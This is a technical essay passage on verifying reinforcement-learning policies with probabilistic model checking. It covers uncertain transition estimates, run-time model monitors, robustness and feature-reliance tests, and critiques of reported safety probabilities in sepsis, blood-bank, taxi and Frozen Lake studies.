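A learned model can also average over conditions that need separate treatment, such as day and night, when a camera's error rates differ. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) avoids this by building a separate probabilistic model of the perception network for each condition.

### Ranges estimated from data

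If the numbers are uncertain, the model can include the uncertainty. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients who received a0 in state 0 of the treatment model and 1,000 who received it in state 1. Hoeffding's formula from the section on simulation, solved for the error, gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\kappa)}{2n}}.$$

The two unknown probabilities each get half of the permitted 5% chance of error, so κ = 0.025. With *n* = 1,000, ε is 0.047. If the observed shares match the model, the probability of moving from state 0 to state 1 lies between 0.653 and 0.747, and the probability of dying in state 1 between 0.153 and 0.247. Multiplying the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds gives a risk of death under the policy between 10.0% and 18.4%, compared with 14% from the model with single numbers. With 100 patients in each state, the range would be about 3% to 30%.

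For larger models, robust value iteration does this calculation on an interval MDP, with the adversary choosing the worst model in the ranges. Fixing the policy also reduces the amount of data needed, because transitions for actions the policy never takes don't have to be estimated. In the sepsis study, less than a third of the transitions remain. But data are often scarce in the states closest to failure, because a reasonable controller seldom visits them. The ranges for those states are therefore wide, and the adversary can choose the worst values in them.

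The true environment lies within the ranges with 95% confidence, and if it does, the failure probability is at most the computed maximum. This assumes that the data came from the environment in which the policy will run, and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The ranges cover only errors in the numbers. In the handover model, wider ranges for the sensor rates would probably have left the result close to 1, because the robot could still try again.

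The bound can also be too pessimistic, though it remains sound. The adversary may change a fixed but unknown probability from one visit to the next. It may also choose different values in different states, even if a single cause, such as the slipperiness of the floor, affects them all. Suppose a robot reaches its goal only if it slips on the first tile and grips on the second, and the probability of slipping is the same on both tiles, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The true chance of success is at least 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. But the adversary can set the probability of slipping to 0.4 on the first tile and 0.6 on the second, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

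Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, built such ranges for systems that use a neural network for perception. They proved that the resulting interval MDP is conservative with high probability, and applied the method to automatic braking with the object detector YOLO11 in CARLA, a driving simulator. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, had earlier used sets of Bayesian priors, which also express uncertainty when data are scarce. Their data came from a real deployment of underwater vehicles, and their framework covers checks before and during a mission.

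### Keeping a certificate after a local change

Sometimes the engineers know where the model has become wrong but not how. A robot may find water on the floor of one room, for instance. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, showed how much of an existing supermartingale certificate survives. Let *V* be a certificate for success with probability at least *p*, and let *m* be the lowest value of *V* in the region where the dynamics may have changed. If *m* is at least 1, the policy still succeeds with probability at least

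$$\min\Bigl(p,\;1-\frac{1}{m}\Bigr),$$

whatever now happens in that region. The reason is that nothing has changed for a run until it enters the region. Up to that point *V* still falls on average, so, as in the original proof, the run gets to a value of *m* with probability at most 1/*m*. In effect, the method treats the whole region as unsafe.

For the walk on the integers, *V*(*x*) = 2^(*x*−5) certified success with probability 96.9%. If the behaviour at 8 and 9 becomes unknown, *m* is 8 and the guarantee drops to 87.5%. The walk avoids those states with probability 98.4%, so the new bound is loose, like the old one. Lutz and colleagues proved that the same certificate cannot give a better threshold if the change is unknown, because the system might get stuck in the changed region. If *m* is below 1, no guarantee remains.

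The VeRecycle experiments used a simulated robot in a warehouse with nine rooms. In one example, an unknown change in a nearby room lowered the certified probability of getting from one room to the next from 0.88 to 0.70. Across 63 combinations of task and changed room, on average, training a new certificate from scratch took 919 seconds and certified a success probability of 0.51. VeRecycle certified higher probabilities on average with about a thousandth of the computation. Retraining from the old certificate gave slightly higher probabilities still, but took much longer than VeRecycle.

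The method is particularly useful when a robot can choose between routes. After a change in one room, the guarantee for the original route across the warehouse fell to zero, but the old certificates still guaranteed a detour with probability at least 0.33. However, the method requires knowing where the change is, and it gives no useful guarantee if the change affects every state, including the starting ones, as a worn tyre does.

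### Monitoring the assumptions at run time

A monitor can look for unreported changes by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. Henzinger and colleagues score each prediction, for example with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Their monitor reports confidence intervals for the average expected score, and the stated confidence level applies to the intervals at all times jointly. One step takes about 260 microseconds even with a million possible next states. Since a score means little in isolation, a variant compares two models and can often identify the better one after a few hundred observations.

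Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, designed monitors that test whether the environment lies within the model's ranges by betting against the model. They point out that a single model learned from data is almost certainly a little wrong, so an engineer would learn nothing new from testing whether it is exactly right. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it at every step, at odds that give no expected profit under any distribution within the ranges. If the model is right, the wealth is a supermartingale, so by the same argument used for certificates, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Raising an alarm at 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm over the entire run to at most 5%, however long the run lasts.

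In one example, a robot moves along a line, and the model puts the probability that a move succeeds between 0.65 and 0.85. The monitor multiplies its wealth by 1.1 if a move to the right succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. Even at 0.85, the average factor is 0.995. But an unmodelled wind has raised the true probability to 0.95 for moves to the right, so the wealth grows by about 4.6% per move and triggers an alarm after roughly 67 such moves.

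The same wind lowers the success rate of moves to the left to 0.55. If the robot moves equally often in both directions, 75% of its moves succeed overall, which is the centre of the model's range, and the average Brier score doesn't change either. A monitor can therefore detect the problem only if it takes direction into account. Kurečka and colleagues let their monitors use additional features for this reason, such as the robot's position. In 925 tests across 23 environments, these monitors detected mismatches faster than earlier monitors did, and the features greatly reduced the number of missed mismatches.

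Bian and Abate's work also implies a limit on all such monitors. Suppose an observer watches one run of *k* steps and guesses whether it came from the model or from the real system, each being equally likely. If no event within *k* steps differs in probability by more than *d* between the two, the best possible observer is right with probability at most ½ + *d*/2. For an error of 0.001 per step and 100 steps, that is at most 55%. A discrepancy big enough to matter will show up eventually, but it may take many runs. If the model lacks a rare fault, the fault may go unnoticed until it causes an accident.

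### Computed probabilities and real failures

Few studies seem to have compared a model-checked probability with failures counted on real hardware. In the closest example, the handover robot, the first computed failure probability was about five in a million, but the observed rate was 12%.

*Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) reports a test of neural controllers on a small wheeled robot. The computed probability of completing a route without hitting an obstacle was at least 0.9829, and all eleven real runs succeeded. Eleven successes rule out only failure rates above 24% at 95% confidence, so they are little evidence for the claimed rate of below 2%. The 0.9829 mainly reflects the chance that sets computed from 600,000 simulated points contain every state the robot could reach. Some of the real runs left those sets, possibly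 because the robot misjudged its own position. When the researchers put oil on one wheel, the robot left the sets and hit an obstacle.

Other comparisons do not test the environment model. Katz and colleagues also model-checked the lookup table that their aircraft networks replace. The results were similar to the networks' bounds, but both analyses used the same assumptions about pilots and intruding aircraft. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a trial at sea in which underwater vehicles used policies from a planning system based on probabilistic model checking. These policies did better than hand-designed ones, so the models were useful for choosing a policy, but the trial does not show whether their probabilities were right.

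On this evidence, the critics are right about the size of the problem. In the hallway and in the handover trials, the decisive error was a mechanism that the model lacked or misrepresented, and more precise numbers would not have fixed it. The defenders can point out that the researchers found and corrected the faulty assumption in both cases, although they could do so only after the real system had failed. The corrected model or simulation then showed similar failures.

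### What would settle the dispute

A convincing test would freeze the policy and the model and state a range for the failure probability before the system goes into service, then count failures in runs that were not used to build the model. The test would have to be repeated on many different systems. If ranges with a stated confidence of 95% contained the observed rate in about 95% of them, the critics' objection would be much weaker for systems of that kind. It would also help to record whether each failure came from a mechanism in the model, since two errors can cancel out and leave the total correct.

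Such a test is feasible for moderate risks. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 1,600 runs, which a fleet of delivery robots could complete in days. Distinguishing one in a million from two in a million takes about 16 million runs. Claims about risks that small will have to rest on separate tests of the parts of the model, such as how often a brake fails and whether one failure makes the next more likely.

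## Testing robustness and feature reliance by checking altered policies

Even if a policy has zero probability of failure in a correct environment model, an engineer may want to know whether it stays safe when a sensor drifts, and which measurements it depends on. Two policies with the same failure probability can differ in both respects. To test a policy for these properties, researchers alter the policy or its inputs, rebuild the induced chain, check the same property again and compare the results.

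Let *g*(*s*) be the observation that the network receives when the true state is *s*. The network acts on *g*(*s*), but the environment continues from *s*, so the altered chain for a deterministic policy π has the transition probabilities

$$P^{\pi\circ g}(s,s')=Tr\bigl(s,\pi(g(s)),s'\bigr).$$

Suppose a network in the treatment model chooses a0 in state 0 because the patient's blood pressure of 70 is above 65. If a faulty monitor shows 60 and the network switches to a1, the probability of survival falls from 0.86 to 0.32. Both probabilities are exact for the model, so the difference contains no sampling error. Since this experiment changed only the reading, the reading caused the drop.

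### Remapped and merged readings

Feature remapping replaces each value of one feature with a chosen value before the network receives it. In the 2022 COOL-MC paper, Gross and colleagues use it to test the policy of a taxi that must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. In one version, the network receives a fuel level of 6 whenever the true level is between 6 and 10. The altered policy again produces a Markov chain with a single probability for each question.

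In the bridge study, Gross remapped the condition of bridge 1 from ten levels to three. The probability that a bridge fails within twenty years barely changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%. Yet the condition of bridge 1 had the highest gradient saliency among the three bridges, at 2.09 compared with 1.28 and 0.88. Gradient saliency is the rate at which the network's output changes when an input changes slightly, averaged here over the reachable states.

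These results are consistent because the output can change without changing the chosen action, and the action can change without affecting safety. The three-level version still distinguishes a good bridge from a poor one, so the test shows only that finer ratings of bridge 1 are unnecessary for this policy.

Remapping the year had a much larger effect. When the network always received a year from the final budget cycle (16 to 19), the failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.54%. Gross designed this test to detect whether the policy neglects the bridge near the end of the twenty years, since training does not penalize a collapse after year 20. The result is consistent with such neglect, but the network may also have received combinations of year and bridge condition that were rare in training. Comparing the unaltered policy's spending on similar bridges early and late in the plan would test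 for neglect more directly.

A remapping describes one particular faulty gauge. To cover every way a coarse gauge might mislead the network, COOL-MC can merge values into a permissive policy, which allows several actions in a state. Suppose a taxi refuels at level 4 and drives on at level 5, and its gauge can't tell the two apart. The permissive policy then allows both actions at both levels:

$$\tau(q,i)=\{\pi(q,k): k\in K(i)\},$$

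where *i* is the true fuel level, *K*(*i*) is the set of levels merged with it, and *q* is the rest of the state. Because some choices remain open, the result is an MDP, and the model checker computes a lowest and a highest probability of running out of fuel. The unaltered policy lies between them because its own action is always among those allowed. In the taxi experiments, the two bounds were closer together when the gauge merged fewer levels.

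### The worst error within a limit

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses the same construction for sensor errors of limited size. In each state, the MDP allows every available action that the network would choose for some observation differing from the true state by at most ε in a chosen feature. The maximum failure probability in this MDP is the highest that such errors can cause. A policy is (ε, α)-robust for a property if the errors change the property's probability by at most α.

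Increasing ε can only add actions, so it never improves the worst case. An engineer can therefore try ε = 1, 2, 3 and so on to find the smallest error that raises the failure probability by more than α.

The table shows how much the probability of an unwanted event rose. The last two columns are for the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that shifts inputs by ε in the direction that most disturbs the network's choice.

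| Altered reading | Largest error | Event | Worst case | Attack on this reading | Attack on all readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: fuel | 2 | runs out with a passenger aboard | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi: vertical position | 2 | runs out with a passenger aboard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi: "done" flag | 1 | drives a passenger around forever | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance: position of an obstacle | 1 | collides within 100 steps | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
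| Smart grid: non-renewable output | 1 | blackout within 100 steps | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Stock market: selling price | 1 | bankruptcy | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

With accurate readings, the taxi never runs out of fuel with a passenger aboard. If the fuel gauge can be wrong by up to a fifth of the tank, the probability of running out rises to 1 in the worst case, so a single probability is not enough to judge this policy. The standard attack understated the danger, giving a probability of 0.25 when applied to the fuel reading and 0 when applied to every reading. The worst-case check took 25 seconds, but it needs more memory than the attacks because it stores an MDP instead of a Markov chain.

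Even the worst case covers errors in only one feature. In the collision and smart-grid examples, the attack on all readings did slightly more damage than the worst error in the single reading. The same ε can also be a small error in one feature and a large one in another. An error of 1 is a tenth of the taxi's tank, but it reverses the "done" flag.

The worst case also assumes that the errors are as harmful as possible in every state, as if an attacker who knew the true state had chosen them. An ordinary faulty gauge is less malicious. If it always reads 2 units too high, a remapping gives the exact failure probability. If its error is random and independent at each step, with probability *q*(*e*) for error *e*, the policy behaves like a stochastic one:

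$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\sum_{e:\,\pi(s+e)=a}q(e).$$

The weighted chain for stochastic policies then gives the exact answer. An engineer who knows how a sensor fails should use one of these calculations and keep the worst-case analysis for deliberate attacks or unknown faults.

Retraining a policy to fix one weakness can create others. Gross and colleagues retrained the taxi policy for 5,000 more episodes while attacking its "done" flag. Attacks on this flag no longer had any effect, but attacks on each of the other features now changed the probability of driving a passenger around forever by 1, the largest change possible.

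### Removing an input

In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) removed an input by setting all its outgoing weights to zero, then rebuilt the chain and checked it again.

| Environment | Removed input | Safety or success measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | passenger's horizontal position | finishes two jobs | 1 | 1 |
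| Freeway | one pixel | crosses the road | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Avoidance | agent's horizontal position | no collision within 100 steps | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Stock market | selling price | no bankruptcy | 1 | 1 |

Gross and Spieker conclude that an input does not influence a safety property if removing it leaves the probability unchanged. This goes too far, because they remove an input by setting its weights to zero, which has the same effect as feeding the network a constant zero. For a fuel gauge, zero means an empty tank, which is different from having no information about fuel. In the stock-market experiment, removing the selling price made no difference, but in the earlier robustness test, an error of 1 in the same input raised the probability of bankruptcy by 0.81. The two experiments may have used different networks, but a single policy could easily behave this way if a constant price of zero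 made it trade cautiously and a slightly wrong price made it trade badly.

Inputs can also be redundant. If a robot brakes whenever either of two sensors reports an obstacle, removing one sensor may change nothing, but removing both would stop it from braking for obstacles. Testing inputs one at a time would therefore make both sensors look unimportant. Even if removing an input causes failures, a network trained without that input might have learned to avoid them using the others.

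Gross and Spieker also removed individual connections. In the taxi network's input layer, they could remove more connections without affecting safety by starting with the smallest weights than by choosing at random. No layer was consistently the most important.

### Correlated neurons

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, analyzed a policy network without altering it. They collected the states that a taxi policy can visit before finishing one job or two, and measured how strongly the activations of each pair of neurons correlate across these states. They then built a graph from the correlations and ranked its neurons with PageRank, which gives a neuron a high score if it correlates strongly with other high-scoring neurons.

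For two jobs, the highest-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. Removing them lowered the probability of finishing both jobs from 1 to 0.25. Gross and Spieker suggest that the altered policy picks one of four destinations at random. But the policy is deterministic, so it may instead always drive to the same destination, which would be right a quarter of the time.

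The evidence that the top-ranked inputs matter is that removing them reduced the probability of finishing the job to zero. The correlations alone could not show this, because two neurons can be active together without either affecting the action. For one job, the analysis used only 12 states. Fuel falls during the trip, so it will correlate with any neuron whose activation steadily rises or falls. The passenger's destination and the number of jobs done also ranked highly, although both stay the same until the first job ends. A fair test of the ranking would also remove low-ranked inputs for comparison.

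### Labels for influential features

A permutation test measures influence in each state separately. It replaces one feature's value with values from other states, keeps the rest fixed, and counts how often the network's action changes. COOL-MC can label each state with the feature that changes the action most often, and PCTL can then refer to these labels. For a blood bank that can't order platelets at weekends, for example, the query

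`P=? [ F ("friday" & !"imp_d") ]`

asks for the probability of ever reaching a Friday on which the day of the week (*d*) is not the most influential input.

Unlike removal followed by a new check, the test counts changed actions even if they don't affect safety. The labels also depend on which other states supply the replacement values.

### A sepsis policy that appears to follow past doses

The 2026 sepsis study is the most detailed use of these methods. Gross took its 717 states from a published benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records. For each typical condition, the network receives the averages of 47 measurements across a group of similar patients and chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

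Gross first computed what any policy could achieve in this model. SOFA is a score for organ failure, blood lactate is a sign of metabolic distress, and "high" means in the top quarter.

| Event | Lowest over all policies | Highest over all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever having a high SOFA score | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| High SOFA score and high lactate at the same time | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |

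The choice of treatment can therefore change the survival probability by up to 24 percentage points. Even the best policy for avoiding organ failure leaves a 44% chance of a high SOFA score at some point.

The trained policy reaches the maximum survival probability of 0.8751. It gives no treatment in 32.4% of the states and the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors in 20.4%. About 22% of patients survive without the policy ever treating them, and 54% receive the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors at some point.

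The most influential input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Removing it reduced survival more than removing any other input, and the permutation test ranked it first in 93.4% of the states. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned simply to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organ function. Gross calls this a weakness that the optimal survival probability does not show, and warns that the policy could fail on patients outside the model.

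The policy's training makes this explanation less convincing, because the network first imitated the model checker's optimal policy and then trained behind a shield that replaced every suboptimal action. Its final survival probability matches the optimum to four decimal places, so it must choose an optimal or nearly optimal action in almost every state that matters. Its actions therefore largely reproduce a policy that the model checker computed from the transition probabilities without using the 47 measurements.

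To reproduce this table, the network only has to tell about 700 fixed lists of numbers apart. Any measurement that separates them well will be useful, whatever it means medically. If each list also contained an arbitrary serial number, the network might learn to rely on it, and the permutation test could then rank it first. That ranking would not show that the policy has a habit in how it treats patients. The previous fluid dose may also just help the network tell the lists apart. It could also rank highly because of its scale, if it enters the network in millilitres next to measurements with much smaller values.

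The model also prevents the policy from following its own doses in the way Gross describes. Every time a patient enters a given condition, the network receives the same 47 averages. The "previous dose" among them is the average dose doctors gave patients in that group, regardless of what the policy just gave. The policy's last dose affects this input only by influencing which condition comes next.

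Both tests also create patients who are not in the model. For example, replacing the previous dose while keeping the other 46 values can produce a dose that does not fit the patient's overall fluid balance. Training did not determine what the network should do with such a patient. A large drop in survival shows that the network depends on a plausible value for the previous dose, but not that it ignores the other values. Doctors may also have given more fluid to sicker patients, in which case the dose itself carries information about the patient's condition.

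The label query adds little. It gives a probability of 1 that a run reaches a state where the previous dose is the most influential input, which is unsurprising because 93.4% of all states have that label.

Gross's concern about new patients is still reasonable. In the records, doctors chose the previous dose, whereas in use the policy would choose it. The link between dose and condition could then change, and a network that relies on it might go wrong. A few further checks could test both the habit and this risk:

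- Build a policy that uses only the previous dose and compute its survival probability. If it comes close to 0.8751, a dosing habit is a plausible explanation.
- Train a new network without this input. If it also reaches 0.8751, the input was convenient but not necessary.
- Give the network the measurements of individual patients instead of group averages, and see whether patients in similar condition get different treatments because of their previous dose.

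### The blood bank's ordering policy

Similar problems affect the platelet study, in which Gross removed each input in turn. The inputs include the number of units with one to five days of shelf life left. The unaltered policy has a 2.9% probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps and a 1.1% probability of filling the store, which risks waste.

Removing the input for the freshest stock, with five days left, increased the probability of running out by 1,048%, to about 33%. Removing the input for stock with four days left raised it to about 29%. Gross concludes that the policy relies heavily on these inputs to prevent shortages. But a policy that receives a zero for fresh stock should, if anything, order more and run out less often.

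COOL-MC's rule for unavailable actions may explain this. An order is available only if the order plus the current stock is at most 30 units. A network that receives too low a stock level may select an unavailable order, which the rule replaces with no order. The jump to 33% would then be partly due to this rule. Counting how often the altered network selects an unavailable order would show whether this happens.

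Removing the number of pending orders had no effect. Gross suggests that the policy had learned to manage without it, but a simpler explanation is that the number was already zero whenever the policy made a decision. In the model, each order arrives before the next ordering decision, and the model presumably then resets the count. Removing the feature replaces its value with zero, so the network's input would not change.

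Gross also replaced every order of 14 units, which the policy places in 11.8% of the reachable states, with an order of 6. The probability of running out fell from 2.9% to 2.87%, and that of filling the store from 1.05% to 1.03%. Gross infers that the policy places these orders when it has plenty of stock. The small changes could also mean that later orders make up for the smaller ones, or that the policy seldom reaches these states. The share of states in which the policy places an order is a poor measure of how often it does so. For example, the chain also contains an order of 19 units, but the expected time until the policy first places it is about 400 million steps, or more than 500,000 years. Computing the expected number of 14-unit orders within the 200 steps would show how many decisions the replacement affected.

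## What a safety probability asserts and what it leaves out

To interpret a failure probability of 3%, a reader needs to know the policy, the model, the starting states, the time horizon and what counts as a failure. The reader also needs to know whether 3% is the exact probability in that model, an upper bound or an estimate.

The table gives one result of each kind. The exact result is from Gross's sepsis study, the abstracted one is from Bacci and Parker's work on stochastic policies, and the certified one is from the experiments with logarithmic certificates. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) report the sampled result in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, for a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out.

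| Kind | Full sentence |
|---|---|
| Exact | For the trained sepsis network, in the 717-state model, from a patient drawn at random from those admitted, over unlimited time, the probability of death equals 12.49%. |
| Abstracted | For the car-following network, in the two-car model, from every state in the starting region, within seven steps, the probability of a collision is at most 3.1%. |
| Sampled | For the delivery vehicle, in its simulator, from random positions, within 250 steps, the probability of reaching the goal is estimated at 60.8%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 65%. |
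| Certified | For the pendulum network trained together with its certificate, in the discrete-time pendulum model, from every state in the starting set, over unlimited time, the probability of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state is at least 99.9999%. |

A number from a model checker can still be an estimate. Imrie and colleagues ran 5,000 more trials, counted how often the vehicle moved between coarse states, and gave the resulting Markov chain to PRISM, which returned 60.4%. Each state includes the remaining energy, which falls by one unit per step, so it also fixes the time. Let *N* be the number of trials, *N*ₜ(*s*) the number in state *s* at step *t*, and *N*ₜ(*s*, *s′*) the number that then move to *s′*. PRISM multiplies the share of trials in *s* by the estimated transition probability:

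$$\frac{N_t(s)}{N}\cdot\frac{N_t(s,s')}{N_t(s)}=\frac{N_t(s,s')}{N}.$$

Summing this over all *s* gives the share of trials in *s′* one step later. If the chain keeps every energy level separate, the 60.4% is therefore just the share of the 5,000 trials that reached the goal. Its 95% interval is 59.0% to 61.8%, so the vehicle may or may not meet the requirement of at least 60%.

The printed formulas in this study swap the labels for the goal and for a collision, so the first property, as written, requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. But the reported figures fit the intended meaning.

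### Three quantities called probabilistic guarantees

Researchers use "probabilistic guarantee" for the chance that a run fails, for the confidence that a result is right, and for the share of inputs on which a network picks an unsafe action. These numbers can differ widely for the same policy. Suppose a robot drives down a ten-metre corridor, one centimetre per step, and its network steers into the wall only within one strip ten centimetres long. The network is unsafe at 1% of positions, but every run reaches the strip, so every run fails. An engineer who tests 459 random positions and finds no unsafe action can state with 99% confidence that the network is unsafe at no more than 1% of positions. That statement is correct here, even though the chance that a run fails is 100%.

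Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, call the share of unsafe inputs the violation rate. In their toy example, 8,951 of 10,201 inputs violate the property, a rate of 87.7%. They say the rate can also be read as the probability of violating the property. This is true if all inputs are equally likely, as in their example, but a policy in operation visits some states far more often than others.

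A guarantee can also combine confidence with a share of inputs. The method ε-ProVe, from Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, samples *n* inputs from a region. If all of them are safe, then with confidence

$$\alpha = 1-R^n$$

at least a fraction *R* of the region is safe. For *R* = 0.99 and *n* = 459, this gives the 99% in the corridor example.

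The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues shows how these meanings get mixed. Its main table gives the single label "Probabilistic" to the guarantees of very different methods:

- Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, train a policy to maximise the probability that a run completes a task. They prove that training reaches this maximum in the limit, which by itself gives no failure probability for a policy whose training stopped earlier.
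- *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) also concerns the probability that a run satisfies a property. The survey nevertheless lists it as step-wise, the category for single decisions.
- Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use random samples to tighten the limits on a network's output. Their figure of at least 99% is the confidence in the verifier's answer. The survey describes the method as bounding the probability of unsafe actions.
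- A sampling method from the same family as ε-ProVe maps the inputs that lead to unsafe actions.

Comparing tools by this label could mean comparing a 99% chance of completing a mission with 99% confidence in a statement about one decision.

A safety guarantee and a test record support different claims, even when both cover whole runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports no collisions in ten thousand simulations for policies restricted by a model checker, but guarantees safety only with probability 0.9999. The simulations alone show only that the collision rate is below about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The guarantee limits it to 1 in 10,000, which is a stronger claim as long as the model behind it is right.

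### Averages that hide a high risk

The 12.49% in the sepsis study is an average over all admitted patients, so it could hide a group at high risk. The average would be the same if one patient in twenty had a 90% risk of death and everyone else had an 8.4% risk. Gross mentions that the method can be used to check whether survival differs between patient groups, but reports no rates for any group. Getting these rates takes little extra work, because solving the equations already gives the probability of death from every state.

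Imrie and colleagues tested a difficult group of starting states, in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It reached the goal in 57.6% of 250 trials, below the required 60%, and spent an average of 23.5 steps in zones that could damage its cargo, compared with 15.5 from random positions. They concluded that the vehicle fails its requirements in this situation. The 57.6% is weak evidence on its own that the vehicle misses the 60% requirement, because the 95% interval is about 51% to 64%, but the increase in time spent in the zones is large.

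In the same study, the vehicle must also spend no more than 20 steps in these zones. The PRISM check gave an expected 17.5 steps, but this doesn't show how likely the vehicle is to exceed the limit. The average would be the same if half the missions spent 35 steps there and the other half none. To check the requirement, the model would have to count the steps spent in the zones, so that PRISM could compute the probability that the count exceeds 20.

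### Horizons that end too early and events that miss harm

The blood bank's 2.9% probability of running out of platelets covers 100 days. If the risk stays constant, the probability is about 10% over a year and 66% over ten years. Some failures cannot happen early. A taxi that starts with ten units of fuel and uses one per move cannot run out within nine moves, so a nine-move check gives a probability of zero even if the taxi never refuels. Repeating the check with longer horizons shows whether the probability is still rising.

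An event can also be too narrow. Suppose a hospital judged sepsis policies only by how often patients develop a high SOFA score, which measures organ failure. In Gross's model, at least 5.04% of patients die without ever having a high score, whatever the policy. The trained policy's total death rate is 12.49%, so the hospital would miss at least two fifths of the deaths under that policy.

### A perfect zero on Frozen Lake

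A policy can satisfy a safety property by never attempting its task. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) gives an example. The paper uses five language models as policies for Frozen Lake, the slippery-ice game from the 2022 benchmarks. Measured by the probability of falling into the water, Mistral 7B, a small open model, was the safest policy, at exactly 0. The trained baseline network had a probability of 0.18, and the other four language models had between 0.96 and 0.98.

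The chain induced by Mistral's agent, however, had only 4 states and 10 transitions. The lake's 16 squares are numbered row by row from 0 to 15. The agent starts at 0, and the frisbee is at 15. The shortest route between them takes six moves, so a chain containing both would have at least seven states. The agent therefore never reaches the frisbee.

The counts also show what the model does. Always choosing "up" gives the following chain, because the agent can slip sideways and stays where it is if it hits the edge:

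| Square | Possible next squares | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |

The agent slides back and forth along the top edge forever. This produces the reported 4 states and 10 transitions, and no other choice of actions on this map gives a probability of zero with four states.

A reach-avoid query exposes this:

`P=? [ !"water" U "frisbee" ]`

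The probability of reaching the goal is 0 for Mistral, about 0.82 for the trained network if all its runs end, and at most 0.04 for the other language models. Ranked by this probability, Mistral drops from first place to last. A requirement should not demand a probability above 14/17, because no policy on this lake can exceed that.

Rules with a condition can also hold trivially. "Whenever the alarm sounds, the robot stops" is true of a robot whose alarm never sounds. A second query for the probability that the alarm ever sounds would reveal this.

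### Differences between the checked and the deployed policy

The code between the sensors and the network is part of the policy. Gross and colleagues write a language-model policy as

$$\pi(s)=O\bigl(f(I(s))\bigr),$$

where *I* turns the state into a prompt, *f* is the language model and *O* extracts an action from its answer. The computed probability applies to this combination, and a reworded prompt may produce a different policy. Robots with small trained networks have similar code. Suppose a lidar reports centimetres, the network expects metres, and a programmer forgot the conversion. An obstacle 1.5 metres away then enters the network as 150. A model checker that passes its own state directly to the network never runs the faulty code. If the code has no memory, engineers can include it in the check by generating a raw sensor reading for each state and passing it through the deployed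 software.

Fixing the random seed can make a policy look more predictable than it is. Gross and colleagues fixed the seeds so that the same prompt always produces the same answer. Suppose a language model chooses "up" with probability 0.99 on each of the four squares along the top edge. If its answers on different squares are independent, about 96% of seeds give "up" on all four, and the check returns a probability of zero for falling into a hole. Without a fixed seed, the model draws a new answer on every visit and will eventually choose another action. On squares 1 and 3, any other action can put the agent in a hole.

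Retraining a policy after the check invalidates the result. As the Racetrack experiments showed, further training can make a policy worse in some areas while its average reward rises. Compressing a network by rounding its weights can also change the action wherever two actions have nearly equal scores. Engineers can store a checksum of the weights with the result so that anyone can later confirm which network was checked.

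Rounding in the solver matters most for very small probabilities. If an algorithm guarantees an absolute error of at most one in a million and computes a failure probability of 0.4 in a million, the true value could be anywhere from zero to 1.4 in a million, so the result cannot show that a policy meets a limit of one in a million. A method that bounds the relative error can show this, and so can a checkable certificate for the result.

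### The place of the number in a safety case

In many industries, a developer must present a safety case before a system goes into service. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

Imrie and colleagues extend this guidance to reinforcement learning and want model checking to be part of the evidence. In their process, an independent team verifies the trained policy with random tests, targeted tests and a formal model, following a plan that the developers have not seen. They recommend trying to build the model even if it cannot directly show whether the policy meets its requirements, because building it makes engineers explore the problem and can help explain test results. Another argument for model checking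 is that requirements such as "at least 60% of missions succeed" are about probabilities, so a safety case needs a way to calculate or estimate them.

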